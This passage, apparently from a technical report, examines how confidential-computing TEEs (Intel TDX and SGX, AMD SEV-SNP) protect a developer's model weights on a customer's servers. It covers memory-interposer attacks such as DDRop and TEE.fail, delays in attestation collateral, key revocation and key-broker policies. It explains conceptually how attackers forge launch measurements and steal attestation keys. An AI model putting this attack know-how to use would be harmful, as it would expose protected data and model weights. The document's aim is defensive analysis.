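The vendors can say they never promised this protection. Chuang and colleagues themselves cite documents from 2020 to 2022 in which Intel and AMD stated that their TEEs do not fully withstand physical attacks. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) describes the protections that TDX and SGX still provide against an attacker with access to the memory. TDX uses logical integrity by default, while an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a check value to each piece of memory.

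| What the physical attacker does | Protection in logical integrity mode | Protection in cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reads memory | Partial | Partial |
| Alters memory | None | Partial |
| Puts back old contents | None | None |

Intel claims protection against software attacks in all six cases. It is less frank about physical attacks in some of its other documents. In its TDX white paper, Intel claims some defence against an attacker who modifies, relocates or aliases memory contents through the memory interface, and excludes only the replay of old contents. A developer who read only the white paper could expect more protection from the default mode than the table supports.

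The vendors also had an engineering reason. The older SGX for personal computers changed its encryption with every write, which defeats this class of attack, but it supported at most 512 MB of protected memory. Servers needed up to 1 TB, so Intel gave up the stronger encryption to support that much memory. It has since discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance. Both vendors assume that the data centre's operator will keep attackers away from the hardware.

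The researchers object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from that same operator. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, contrasts the result with the promise to protect data even from the cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere with a trusted attestation status. The operators of these networks use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs a node. Some of them had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, a view that is harder to defend when hobbyists can carry one out for less than $1,000.

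*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an attacker could reach a server in a large data centre. A technician or contractor might have access to the racks, someone could plant a device while the server is in transit, or law enforcement could compel the operator to grant access. The paper's own attack needs only one brief visit, after which the attacker can do the rest through software.

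The two sides disagree more about what buyers have a right to expect than about the facts. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, which is roughly what the vendors assume. That advice works for a developer who rents servers from a large provider with guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. It doesn't help in the running example, where the developer wants to keep out the customer, who owns the building and employs the technicians.

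AMD's record also makes the threat model look less decisive than its bulletins suggest. Whether firmware can fix the problem seems to predict AMD's response better than whether the attacker needs physical access. AMD released firmware against the code-execution flaw in its Secure Processor, although that attack also requires physical access. In its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD offered firmware against BadRAM, an earlier attack that gave the processor false information about its memory layout, and recommended memory modules with locked settings, but it offers nothing against the interposers.

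### Why firmware cannot repair the memory encryption

The interposer attacks work because the memory encryption in current servers is deterministic and lacks freshness. Without freshness, the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version.

Deterministic encryption reveals when a value repeats. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, and an observer sees the encrypted values X, Y, X, X. He can't decrypt them, but he knows that the first, third and fourth answers agree. If he learns from another source that the first answer was "yes", he can read all four. Intel describes the same problem for real memory, which a processor encrypts in 16-byte blocks. An observer can build a separate dictionary for each block. Intel's partial protection against reading therefore holds only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, as when he removes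 a memory module from a server that has just lost power.

Software can make this harder by mixing random data into each block. Intel warns that doing so just once only enlarges the dictionary, and that changing the random data with every write takes more memory. Intel could in principle rewrite its certification and quoting enclaves to do this and retire the old versions through a TCB recovery. That might protect the PCK from a passive interposer. It would not protect the weights or the developer's own keys, as the theft from the Secret network showed, unless the developer also changed the software in the VM.

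Freshness is a separate problem. In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor stores a 28-bit check value with each 64-byte line of memory. The check value depends on four things:

check value = MAC(secret key, encrypted data, address, ownership bits)

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. An attacker who alters a line has about a 1 in 268 million chance of guessing the new check value. If he instead restores an old line together with its old check value, he doesn't have to guess, because the formula doesn't change with time and the old pair is still valid.

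The processor could prevent this by keeping a counter for each line of memory, raising it with every write, and storing the counters where an attacker can't reach them. But 1 TB of memory has about 17 billion lines, too many counters to fit inside the processor. Designers can store most of the counters in ordinary memory and protect them with further counters, repeating this until the last few fit on the chip. Each memory access then requires several others, which slows the server down.

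No firmware update can add any of this to an existing server. Encryption happens in circuits between the processor's caches and the memory, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change those circuits. New processors would need a new encryption engine, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for one.

Firmware can check the memory when a server starts, but Battering RAM showed that an attacker can evade such checks. Intel's firmware looks for aliases, two addresses that lead to the same place in memory, before it enables SGX or TDX. An attacker can use an unprotected address to reach data behind a protected one. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than 50 euros that behaves normally during start-up and creates aliases afterwards. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker can then corrupt or replay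 encrypted memory. The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4.

Battering RAM's method is impractical on DDR5, which transmits commands differently. DDRop, which many of the same researchers published in September 2026, gets around this by discarding writes. The processor continues as if it had stored a new value, but the memory keeps the old one, which decrypts without an error. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first attack to actively interfere with DDR5 in this way. The parts cost $159, and unlike TEE.fail's equipment, the device does not slow the memory down. Higher memory speeds, which the WireTap researchers had suggested as one obstacle to attackers, therefore no longer hinder them much.

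The TDX module clears each new section of the table that maps a VM's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded the writes that do this, so the section kept old contents they had prepared, and their own VM could then reach any address in the server. In the default mode, they could switch another VM into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. They then copied that VM's memory unencrypted and restored the original data, which left the victim's attestation unchanged.

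They also overwrote the launch measurement of a VM they controlled, in both modes. In the running example, the customer could use this to obtain the decryption key without stealing a PCK. He would start a VM with his own software, replace its measurement with that of the developer's image, and request a quote. The hardware would sign the false measurement with its genuine key, and the broker would release the decryption key to his software.

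Intel could still revoke that server's certificate if it learned what had happened, but the developer would be even less likely to find out than after TEE.fail. No second copy of the key exists to turn up elsewhere, and the customer can remove the interposer once he has the weights. In principle, the TDX module could read back its most sensitive writes to check that they had arrived, which might complicate this attack. Every other program on the server would still have no assurance that its own writes had arrived.

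### Whether a machine can get a new key

An honest company may learn that someone has copied its server's PCK, or buy a used server and fear that a previous owner copied it. The company would want to give the machine a new key and revoke the old one. After TEE.fail, Elod asked on Intel's user forum which procedures Intel supports for this, whether they require a full TCB recovery, and how long it takes before verifiers reject the compromised key. Elod also asked whether a company could combine such a procedure with a physical audit and then lock the server away. Nobody had replied by November 29, 2025.

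Intel has not publicly described a procedure for this case. In its notice about the bot, it told verifiers what to do but did not explain how the owner of the affected machine could regain their trust. Intel's general documentation supports some conclusions about what each available step would achieve.

| Step | The machine's own key | The stolen PCK |
|---|---|---|
| Update that raises one of the platform's SVNs | The machine gets a new PCK | It works until Intel marks the old level OutOfDate |
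| New TDX module only | The PCK stays the same | It keeps working |
| SGX factory reset on a multi-processor server | The server sets up its keys again, presumably with a new PCK | It keeps working until Intel revokes it |
| Intel revokes the certificate | The machine needs a PCK whose certificate Intel has not revoked | It fails wherever the verifier has the new list |

An update helps because TEE.fail yields a PCK and not the root key, so a TCB recovery eventually retires the stolen PCK along with the old firmware. This may take a long time, because some recoveries, like the one in February 2026, change only the TDX module and leave the PCK valid. Someone who stole the PCK of a fully updated 5th-generation server in autumn 2025 could still have used it in June 2026 unless Intel had revoked it, because Intel's table listed no later recovery at that point. The thief could also have claimed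 to run the February module, because he writes the report that contains the version number.

On a server with several processors, a factory reset also replaces the joint root keys, which the server generates itself. Sakurai suggests a reset for organisations that want to clear old platform data before putting a server into use. A single-processor machine derives its PCK from a secret in its fuses, which a reset can't change.

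However, the reset leaves the old certificate valid, so the thief can keep using the old identity even though the honest company's machine has a new one. To stop him, Intel would have to revoke the old certificate. Its notice invites reports from people who suspect malicious use of a key, but it is unclear whether Intel would also revoke a certificate for an owner who has no evidence of misuse and wants to retire an identity.

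None of these steps works against a thief who keeps the machine, because he can let the server update, attach the interposer again and steal the new PCK. Re-provisioning is useful to a company that has secured a server whose old key may have been stolen. The developer in the running example gains nothing from it, because the customer who might have stolen the first key would also have access to the second.

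Intel has begun to offer a way to prove who owns a server. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The statement contains the Platform Instance ID, which also appears in the PCK certificates of multi-processor servers. The verifier checks that the two IDs match, so an attacker with a key from his own server can't pass that server off as a cloud provider's. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for the scheme that extracts the IDs from certificates, quotes and platform manifests.

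If a factory reset changes the Platform Instance ID, as its definition suggests, the scheme would also help the buyer of a used server. The buyer could reset the machine and endorse only its new identity. A verifier that required the endorsement would then reject quotes under the old key, even if Intel never revoked it.

Intel's scheme covers only SGX and TDX. Sakurai's alternative, TEE Anchor, also covers AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, and adds about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX quote. The organisation that manages a server issues a certificate for the server's chip identifier and publishes its own revocation list, so it can revoke a server without waiting for the vendor. One entry covers every firmware version because updates do not change the chip identifier.

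Both schemes depend on the honesty of whoever signs the statement. A bank that rents servers can learn from an endorsement that its VM is running in its cloud provider's data centre and not on a thief's machine. In the running example, the customer owns the server and would sign the endorsement. His signature would confirm that the server is in his building, which the developer already knows.

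## How long unpatched machines keep passing attestation

A verifier with Intel's default settings can accept an unpatched server as current for a year after Intel discloses the flaw, and stored collateral can extend that by up to 30 days. Relying parties can get newer data much sooner, but only if they request it. AMD and Nvidia have no comparable schedule, so the delay for their chips depends mostly on when the developer raises its own minimum versions.

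### From private report to refused key

| Stage | Who controls it | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and private report | Whoever finds the flaw, then Intel | Five months for the 2025 review of TDX |
| Embargo | Intel, usually by agreement with the finder | Eight months for ÆPIC Leak |
| Firmware release | Intel | In one case, three months after Intel acknowledged the flaw |
| New BIOS | The board or server maker | A median of 52 days after disclosure |
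| Installation | The operator | No limit |
| New collateral | Intel | Same day or twelve months, depending on the verifier's request |
| Refreshed cache | Whoever runs the verifier's cache | Up to 30 days |
| Enforced policy | The relying party | No limit |

Some of these stages overlap, so the total time is less than their sum. Honest operators' servers stay vulnerable until they install the update. A customer who wants to steal the weights can skip the update, so protection against him depends on how soon Intel discloses the flaw and publishes collateral, and how soon the developer's verifier uses it.

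Every affected server keeps passing attestation during the embargo, which can last for months. The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that exposed secrets from SGX, told Intel about it on December 5, 2021, and the public learned of it on August 9, 2022, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed* on the research website SGX.Fail. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes a five-month review of TDX by Google and Intel engineers. The review ended by the third quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Intel disclosed the flaws the engineers had found.

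The BIOS figure comes from *SoK*, the paper behind the website, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched the files for microcode. Of about 173,000 microcode updates, roughly 5,300 were the first to fix one of six known SGX flaws on a particular device. HP released these fixes fastest, a median of 25 days after disclosure, and Lenovo slowest, at a median of 125 days. Some products had the fix before the flaw became public.

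These figures are optimistic, because the researchers counted only products for which they found a fix. But the flaws date from 2018 to 2020, and manufacturers may have become faster since. Microsoft delivered microcode for three of the six flaws through Windows within a week of disclosure, and for the slowest two in 83 days. At the time, though, microcode loaded by the operating system could not restore a machine's attestation status.

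The researchers also measured how long new microcode, security-related or not, took to reach other products after the first BIOS update that included it. The median was 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD. Lenovo's median for AMD was 1,043 days, which the researchers suspect is partly a result of their method.

Swidowski and colleagues point out that if an operator patches microcode on a running TDX server, the report does not reflect the patch until the operator restarts the quoting enclave. They also found that a confidential VM that moves to another server is not notified of changes in the TCB beneath it. In the running example, the customer could start the VM on a patched server, receive the decryption key, and then move the VM to an unpatched one.

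The developer can partly defend against this, because the attestation report includes measurements of the program that handles the move and of the policy it follows. The developer can therefore refuse a policy that permits unpatched destinations. But the developer has to check these measurements, because TDX does not authenticate the program or enforce rules on the policy. Intel has proposed building the program into the TDX module, where the operator could not replace it.

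On AMD servers, too, the report can lag behind the firmware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer, explains that a report lists both the running version and the version whose key signed the report. After an update, a server can keep signing with the older key until AMD's service offers the new certificate. AMD lets operators fetch certificates in advance, so they should often be able to avoid this wait. A developer who checked only the running version would avoid rejecting such servers, but would lose the protection of the hash chain, which covers only the version tied to the signing key.

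### "Early" and "standard"

A verifier or its cache can include an "update" parameter when it requests TCB Info from Intel. With "early", Intel's service returns the newest collateral, normally from the day of disclosure. With "standard", the default, it starts returning the same data twelve months later. Intel lists both dates for its recent recoveries, though those for TCB-R 18 are in an older edition of the same page.

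| Recovery | "Early" | "Standard" |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 18 | November 12, 2024 | November 12, 2025 |
| TCB-R 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

Suppose the customer's server has a 5th-generation Xeon with every fix up to TCB-R 18 and safe settings. TCB-R 19 did not affect this processor. TCB-R 20 required new microcode in the BIOS and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, and the customer installed neither. Two developers check the server on January 15, 2026, with new collateral and the same policy, which accepts only UpToDate.

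| | Developer using "standard" | Developer using "early" |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral in use | TCB-R 18 | TCB-R 20 |
| Newest fixes required | November 2024 | August 2025 |
| Server's status | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| Decryption key | Released | Refused |

By that day, the flaws had been public for five months. The developer using "standard" would have kept releasing keys to this server until August 12, 2026, and for up to 30 days longer if the verifier had downloaded its collateral just before then. A server with all the August fixes would also have been UpToDate under either setting, so the developer using "standard" could not have told the two servers apart.

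The same gap exists now for TCB-R 21. On Intel's published schedule, "standard" has returned TCB-R 20 since August 2026 and will not require the February 2026 fixes until February 10, 2027. Those fixes include the fix for the race condition in the TDX module. Intel aims for two recoveries a year, so a verifier on the default setting will usually be about two recoveries behind.

### Why Intel waits, and Fortanix's objection

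Intel delays enforcement to avoid cutting off users who have not yet updated. Manufacturers' patching times support some delay, because a developer using "early" may refuse a customer on the day of disclosure, before the maker of the customer's server has released a BIOS update. But twelve months is far longer than even Lenovo's median patching time of 125 days. Cutting off users is also a bigger concern for a service with millions of unknown users than for a model developer that can individually warn its few dozen business customers.

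Intel's services use different defaults. Trust Authority applies a new recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. On the same day, it could have reported the server in the example as OutOfDate while a verifier on default settings reported it as UpToDate.

Jethro Beekman of Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, describes another problem in *Act now* (2025). A relying party that wants the newest TCB Info might not get it, because Intel signs several editions that are valid at the same time. A verifier that relied only on Intel's root certificate could not tell whether its edition was outdated, so an operator could delay an update for a year without the workload's owner noticing.

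Verifiers often do not download collateral themselves. Intel requires a cache in production, and the operator may run it. In the running example, the customer could set the cache to request "standard" and pass the result to the developer's verifier. The customer would not have to forge anything, because the data would have Intel's genuine signature and a current expiry date.

The problem grew as Intel lengthened the delay. According to Beekman, valid editions had once been at most six weeks apart. Intel kept the outdated edition valid for up to six months for the March 2024 recovery, and extended the period to twelve months for the November 2024 recovery. Fortanix reported the problem to Intel in September 2024.

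### TCB evaluation data numbers

Every edition of TCB Info contains a TCB evaluation data number, which rises with each recovery and is 20 for TCB-R 20. Intel uses the same number for all processor models and for the identities of its signing enclaves, so a verifier can check that all its collateral belongs to the same recovery.

Verifiers had no authenticated way to tell which edition number of the collateral was newest until April 2025, when Intel began publishing a signed list of the numbers with the date of each recovery. A verifier can now compare the number in its collateral with the list and reject an edition that is too old. Beekman urged anyone running a verifier to add this check, and anyone buying verification as a service to ask whether the provider had added it.

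The list itself could be out of date. It is valid for 30 days in Intel's sample response, so a customer who supplied an old list along with old collateral could hide a new recovery for about a month. That is still much better than a year, and a developer can avoid the problem by downloading the list directly from Intel.

Relying parties can also use the numbers to request an edition between "early" and "standard". In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel describes a user who wants the data for the first of two recoveries that occurred within twelve months of each other. "Early" would return the data for the second recovery and "standard" the data for the recovery before both, so the user requests the data for the first by number.

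In January 2026, for example, "standard" returned 18 and "early" returned 20, so a verifier could request 18, 19 or 20. A request for 17 would have returned the error "410 Gone", and a request for 21 would have returned "404 Not Found". A developer who hard-codes a number has to keep raising it. When "standard" moved to 19 in May 2026, 18 stopped working, and a verifier that kept requesting it would have had no valid collateral once its stored copy expired.

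A developer can use the dates in the list to set its own grace period. If it gave customers 90 days to update, its verifier would have kept requesting number 19 after TCB-R 20 began on August 12, 2025, then switched to 20 on November 10. The server in the example would have lost access in November 2025 instead of August 2026.

Intel's guide to Trust Authority suggests another kind of grace period, based on the date of the machine's own TCB level. Its sample policy accepts a machine that is not up to date if that date is less than seven months old. A developer who copies this policy may give operators different amounts of time to patch, depending on the spacing of recoveries. If a level dated May 13, 2025 becomes outdated on August 12, the operator has four months, until December 13. If the level dates from November 12, 2024, the seven months ended in June, so the machine fails attestation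 on August 12.

### Errors in the collateral and the software

The newest data can be wrong. From mid-May 2025, the TCB-R 19 collateral required a new BIOS on some servers that didn't need one. Scott_R_Intel announced a correction for August 8 for three of the affected processor families, with the rest to follow. Anyone who had cached the collateral then had to refresh it.

The error affected only verifiers that requested "early" or the number 19. Those on the default setting did not receive TCB-R 19 until May 2026, long after the first corrections. Waiting thus lets other users find mistakes first, a benefit Intel does not mention when it explains grace periods. This error may have made a developer using "early" refuse some properly patched servers for about three months, but it would not have made them send a key to a vulnerable one.

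The error in Intel's verification library was less safe, because it left out advisories that a policy may depend on. A developer might see five advisories instead of seven. Intel named two missing advisories for TCB-R 18 and three more for TCB-R 20, although not every processor was affected by all three. Until a corrected library was ready, Intel added the missing advisories to another part of the collateral, which helped only in some cases.

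| TDX module | Rest of the platform | Advisory list before the workaround | Advisory list with the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Complete | Complete |
| Outdated | Current | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Current | Outdated | Complete | Some advisories appear more than once |
| Outdated | Outdated | Incomplete | Complete |

The workaround did not help if the module was the only outdated part of a server. TCB-R 21 changed only the module, so every server that had been fully up to date was now in that state. The corrected library, version 1.24, came out in late 2025, but developers had to install it themselves. A developer still using the old version in February 2026 would probably have received an incomplete list for these servers.

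### PowerDVD and the Secret network

Van Schaik and colleagues also looked at what happens when a service accepts machines with known flaws. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It used SGX to keep the discs' decryption keys from the PC's owner. Few owners install BIOS updates, so CyberLink let machines with an out-of-date status play the discs.

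The researchers extracted the SGX attestation keys from a PC whose Skylake processor was vulnerable to Foreshadow, a 2018 attack. They could then sign their own attestation reports and run CyberLink's protected program outside SGX, where they could inspect it. CyberLink's server could not distinguish this copy from a genuine one and sent it the keys for decrypting discs. With those keys, anyone could play the discs without SGX.

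PowerDVD on users' own PCs is close to the running example. In both, the system is meant to keep out the person who has the hardware, and a remote server releases a key based on an attestation report. CyberLink's server received an accurate warning that the machine was out of date, but its policy was to ignore the warning. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep this policy because it could not make its users update.

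The Secret network's stricter policy did not keep vulnerable machines out. The network admitted only machines that passed its attestation checks, but for months after the disclosure of ÆPIC Leak, Intel's attestation service still gave vulnerable machines a fully trusted status. The researchers bought a server with a vulnerable Xeon, registered it as a node, and received an encrypted copy of the master key that all the network's nodes share. They then used the flaw to read the key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

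An attacker needed Intel's delay only to register a vulnerable machine. Once the machine had the encrypted copy, its owner could extract the key offline at any later time. The network blocked all new registrations on October 4, 2022, three days after the researchers confirmed that the flaw affected it and eight weeks after the public disclosure. An attacker only had to register a suitable PC before the block, which took no special skill.

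Intel had planned the TCB recovery for March 7, 2023, seven months after disclosure. After the researchers contacted it, Intel moved the date to November 29, 2022 for some platforms, but to January for popular servers and desktops. Secret's developers relied on Intel's service to decide whether a machine passed attestation, so at first they could keep vulnerable machines out only by also blocking safe ones. A month later, they began to readmit processor types that did not have the flaw. A developer who runs a verifier today can request "early" collateral on the day of disclosure if Intel starts the recovery that day.

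The number of unpatched machines in use is harder to determine. Van Schaik and colleagues could measure when manufacturers offered a fix but not whether owners installed it, and they suspected many owners had not. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the block were potentially vulnerable. SGX.Fail cautions that this estimate leaves out attackers who registered a safe machine and then prepared a vulnerable one without leaving a trace on the network.

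### When servicing ends

An old processor eventually stops passing attestation, even if its operator has installed every update. Intel ends support in two steps. At the End of Servicing Updates date, Intel stops providing fixes to the general market but may sell extended servicing. From the next recovery, TCB Info for that processor includes a notice that this date has passed. Intel does not say that the notice changes the machine's status. A developer who sees it should ask whether the customer has paid for extended servicing. Without it, the machine may be missing fixes that others have received.

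The second step is the End of Servicing Lifetime. After the next recovery following it, the machine can no longer get a positive result, and the operator can pass attestation again only by replacing the hardware.

The same delay seems to apply here as to any other recovery. Intel promises the negative result only to verifiers that request "early" or the newest number. Suppose a processor's servicing lifetime ends in March 2027 and the next recovery begins that August. A verifier using "early" would reject the processor in August 2027, while one using the default setting would presumably accept it until August 2028. The server could then have the status UpToDate for 17 months after Intel stopped checking whether it was secure.

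## What a model developer controls when the vendor runs the revocation

A model developer can only refuse to release its own decryption key. It cannot revoke an Intel, AMD or Nvidia key or make a customer install an update. In the running example, where the customer keeps the encrypted weights on its own servers, the developer depends on the rules its key broker follows. When those rules are stricter, honest customers usually lose some working time.

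### Who decides what

The developer decides which machines and which software may have the decryption key. Intel's guide for operators leaves the choice of checks to whoever verifies the quote, so the developer may set stricter or looser checks than Intel recommends. The chip vendor decides whether a weakness counts as a flaw in its product, when the public learns of it, and which certificates to revoke. The customer decides when to install updates, who may enter the server room, and which server runs the developer's VM.

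The developer can withhold a key only when a machine asks for one, and it can lose this power by running the key broker in the wrong place. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares three locations for the broker, which holds the key. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. If the developer runs the broker on its own machine, it avoids this risk but has to build the attestation checks itself. It can also run the broker inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory.

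Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who hosts the key service can technically decrypt the weights if only software policies protect the key. A broker on the customer's premises therefore needs its own TEE, and Confidential AI puts its broker in a confidential VM. A flaw in the TEE then exposes both the model and the broker, which may hold the keys for every server. A broker in the developer's building avoids this, but the customer's servers need a connection to it.

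### The broker's rules

The developer can require firmware versions that the vendor does not enforce yet. How much work this creates for the customer depends on the fix. A new TDX module may not even need a restart, so a developer could reasonably require it within days. A new BIOS has to come from the server maker, so a reasonable deadline would be two or three months. Intel names three tools for writing such rules: its Trust Authority service, the open-source broker Trustee, and a sample appraisal engine in its attestation software.

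The broker has to compare its minimum patch level with a value that an attacker cannot forge. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the company's audit of Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages, which uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. The WhatsApp app originally read the patch level from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could have written a false one. Meta changed the app to read the level from AMD's certificate. Meta keeps the minimums in the app's source code, so raising one presumably requires an update on every user's phone, whereas a developer with a central broker has to change only one policy.

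The developer also needs to retire its own vulnerable software. Suppose the VM image has a bug that lets the host run code inside the VM. The developer ships a corrected image, but the customer keeps the old one, starts it on a fully patched server, and uses the bug to copy the weights. The attestation report is accurate, and no chip vendor can prevent the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The developer can prevent it by removing the old image's measurement from the broker's policy, but this locks out customers who have not installed the new image.

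Trail of Bits found two bugs of this kind in Meta's system. The VM loaded some settings after the hardware had measured it, so an insider could have made it load malicious code without changing the measurement. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the server's hardware to the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have used them to add a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta fixed both bugs before launch.

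Using fresh collateral is easier than setting a stricter minimum. Intel's default collateral delays enforcement by twelve months, so the developer should do its own downloads and request the "early" edition. Intel limits the rate of requests, and all anonymous users share one limit, but a daily download under the developer's own access key should stay well within the allowed rate. If a download fails, the broker could continue with the previous day's data and refuse new keys only after several failures, so that a short fault at Intel does not stop the customer's servers.

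### Known chips and inspected rooms

An Intel PCK certificate contains the platform's PPID, and an AMD attestation report contains a chip identifier. The developer can record these identifiers when the customer's servers arrive and tell its broker to release keys only to those machines. The vendor's certificate ties each signing key to its chip, so a thief with a key from some other server cannot put a listed identifier on his reports, even if nobody has reported the theft to the vendor.

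Trail of Bits reports that Meta similarly had to restrict which processors its system trusts, because SEV-SNP does not fully withstand advanced physical attacks. Meta also published the identities of authorised hosts in external logs.

An allow-list creates work whenever hardware changes. If a technician replaces a failed processor, the server may come back with an identity that isn't on the list, and the broker will withhold its key until someone at the developer approves it. The developer may want to list the GPUs as well, which adds more parts that can fail.

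Checking the list does not reveal whether a key was stolen from a listed machine, so someone also has to vouch for the room where the machine is kept. The customer's assurance is worth little if the customer is suspected of stealing the key. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keeps a signed, append-only register of where each chip is located. Before registering a machine, members may inspect it in person or attach radio tags that reveal tampering, and they add it only after a majority vote. Sakurai considers this effort a disadvantage because Sakurai's own scheme, TEE Anchor, lets an organisation endorse its machines alone. But outside verification is useful to a developer who distrusts the machine's owner.

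Another scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, ties the TEE to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component whose certificate the cloud provider issues. Sakurai cites its designers' measurements of about 550 milliseconds to sign with a physical TPM and 300 with a virtual one. This delay hardly matters for a broker that releases a few keys a day. However, the scheme relies on an honest provider, and the running example has no such provider between the developer and the customer.

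The developer could instead pay for its own inspection. An inspector would open each server, look for an interposer at the memory slots, and seal the case. This would not show whether someone had copied a key earlier, so on servers with several processors the inspector should also watch a factory reset and record the server's new identity. The developer should list the Platform Instance ID, which the reset appears to change. The PPID may stay the same after a reset, and Sakurai names resettable identifiers as future work for TEE Anchor.

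An inspection shows the state of the room on one day. An attack like DDRop needs only one brief visit to the server, so the developer would need seals or cameras between inspections. Someone would also have to return whenever a technician replaces a memory module. A customer that keeps its data in-house for confidentiality may not want another company's cameras there.

### Checking again, and hearing sooner

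A broker that checks a server only when the VM starts may not check it again for months. The developer can program the VM to request a new approval every day and to erase the key and the weights if the broker refuses. Policy changes then take effect on running servers within a day. This works against a customer who leaves a server unpatched after disclosure, but not against one who has already copied the weights. It also means that a network failure of more than a day causes an outage, so it is poorly suited to air-gapped sites.

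For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a VM needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an attacker fewer chances to request a key. A service that is offline most of the time can't also answer every server's daily check. But a renewal needs only a signed approval, so the developer can use a separate service, which holds no decryption keys, to check reports around the clock. Staff can then connect the key service for a few minutes when a server starts.

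Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key service and limiting how many copies of a model share a key. If each of the eight servers has its own copy under its own key, a stolen key decrypts only one copy. Every copy contains the same weights, so a thief who decrypts one has the whole model, but the developer can use the separate keys to identify which server a leaked key came from.

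Advance notice from the vendor would give the developer time to prepare. AMD gave server makers the fixes for Fabricked about four months before it published the flaw. Intel refers customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement to further guidance documents. It is unclear whether either company would warn an AI developer before disclosure. A developer with such a warning could postpone shipping a new model or ask the customer to plan a restart, but could not explain why. If its broker suddenly refused to release keys, customers would guess that something was wrong, perhaps weeks before they could fix it.

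### Eight servers, one of them compromised

Suppose an honest company has eight Intel servers running a developer's model (model 1). An administrator there discovers a flaw in the servers' firmware and, 30 days before Intel discloses it, uses it to copy model 1 from server 8. Intel publishes the flaw and new collateral on day 0. The fix requires a new BIOS, which the server maker releases on day 52, the median delay that van Schaik and colleagues measured for older SGX flaws. The company updates its other servers a week later, but the administrator secretly does not update server 8. On day 90, the developer ships model 2 under a new key.

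Under the lax policy, the broker accepts any server that is UpToDate according to Intel's default collateral, and checks it only when a VM starts. Under the strict policy, it uses "early" collateral and checks every server daily. A third, staged policy also uses "early" collateral and daily checks, but lets servers keep running model 1 at the old firmware level for 60 days after disclosure. Under this policy, the broker releases the key to any new model only to servers at the new level.

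| Day | Event | Lax policy | Strict policy | Staged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Administrator copies model 1 | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| 0 | Intel discloses the flaw | All eight servers keep running | All eight stop within a day | All eight keep running |
| 59 | Company updates seven servers | Short restart | Seven servers return | Short restart |
| 60 | Grace period ends | Server 8 keeps running | Server 8 is still off | Server 8 stops within a day |
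| 90 | Developer ships model 2 | Eight servers get the key | Seven servers get the key | Seven servers get the key |
| 365 | Default collateral changes | Server 8 fails at its next start | No change | No change |

None of the policies protects model 1. The lax policy also fails to protect model 2, because server 8 still counts as UpToDate on day 90 and the administrator can use the same flaw again. The lax policy may release more keys to that server until day 365, or up to 30 days longer with stored collateral.

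The strict policy protects model 2, but it leaves the seven honestly managed servers idle for 58 days each (406 server-days in total) while the company waits for a BIOS it cannot get anywhere else. The staged policy also withholds the same key from server 8, but causes no outage beyond the restart.

The strict policy has one advantage over the staged one. The flaw is public from day 0, and the staged policy gives another insider about two months to copy model 1 from any of the other servers. The developer doesn't know on day 0 that the model has already been stolen. If nobody had taken it, the strict policy's 58-day outage might have kept it safe. The better choice depends on how valuable model 1 still is and how hard the flaw is to exploit. The developer may have to judge that difficulty from a few lines in an advisory.

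Now suppose the administrator attacked server 8 with an interposer, as in TEE.fail. He installs the new BIOS when everyone else does, attaches the interposer again, and steals the new PCK. On day 90, server 8 is UpToDate and its chip is on the developer's list, so all three policies release the key to model 2. Only an inspection or cameras might have revealed the attack.

The seven uncompromised servers don't protect model 2 either, because the company's administrator can send its VM to a machine whose secrets have been extracted. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze makes this point about cloud providers, which control scheduling and so need only one such machine to attack a target's job.

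A shorter list of servers reduces this risk. If each server independently had a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 15% for eight servers (1 − 0.98⁸) and about 4% for two. If the customer can manage with less capacity, the developer could release its most valuable model to two inspected servers and an older model to the rest. The calculation does not apply if the company itself is the thief, because it can attack whichever servers are on the list.

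### When the vendor does too little, or too much

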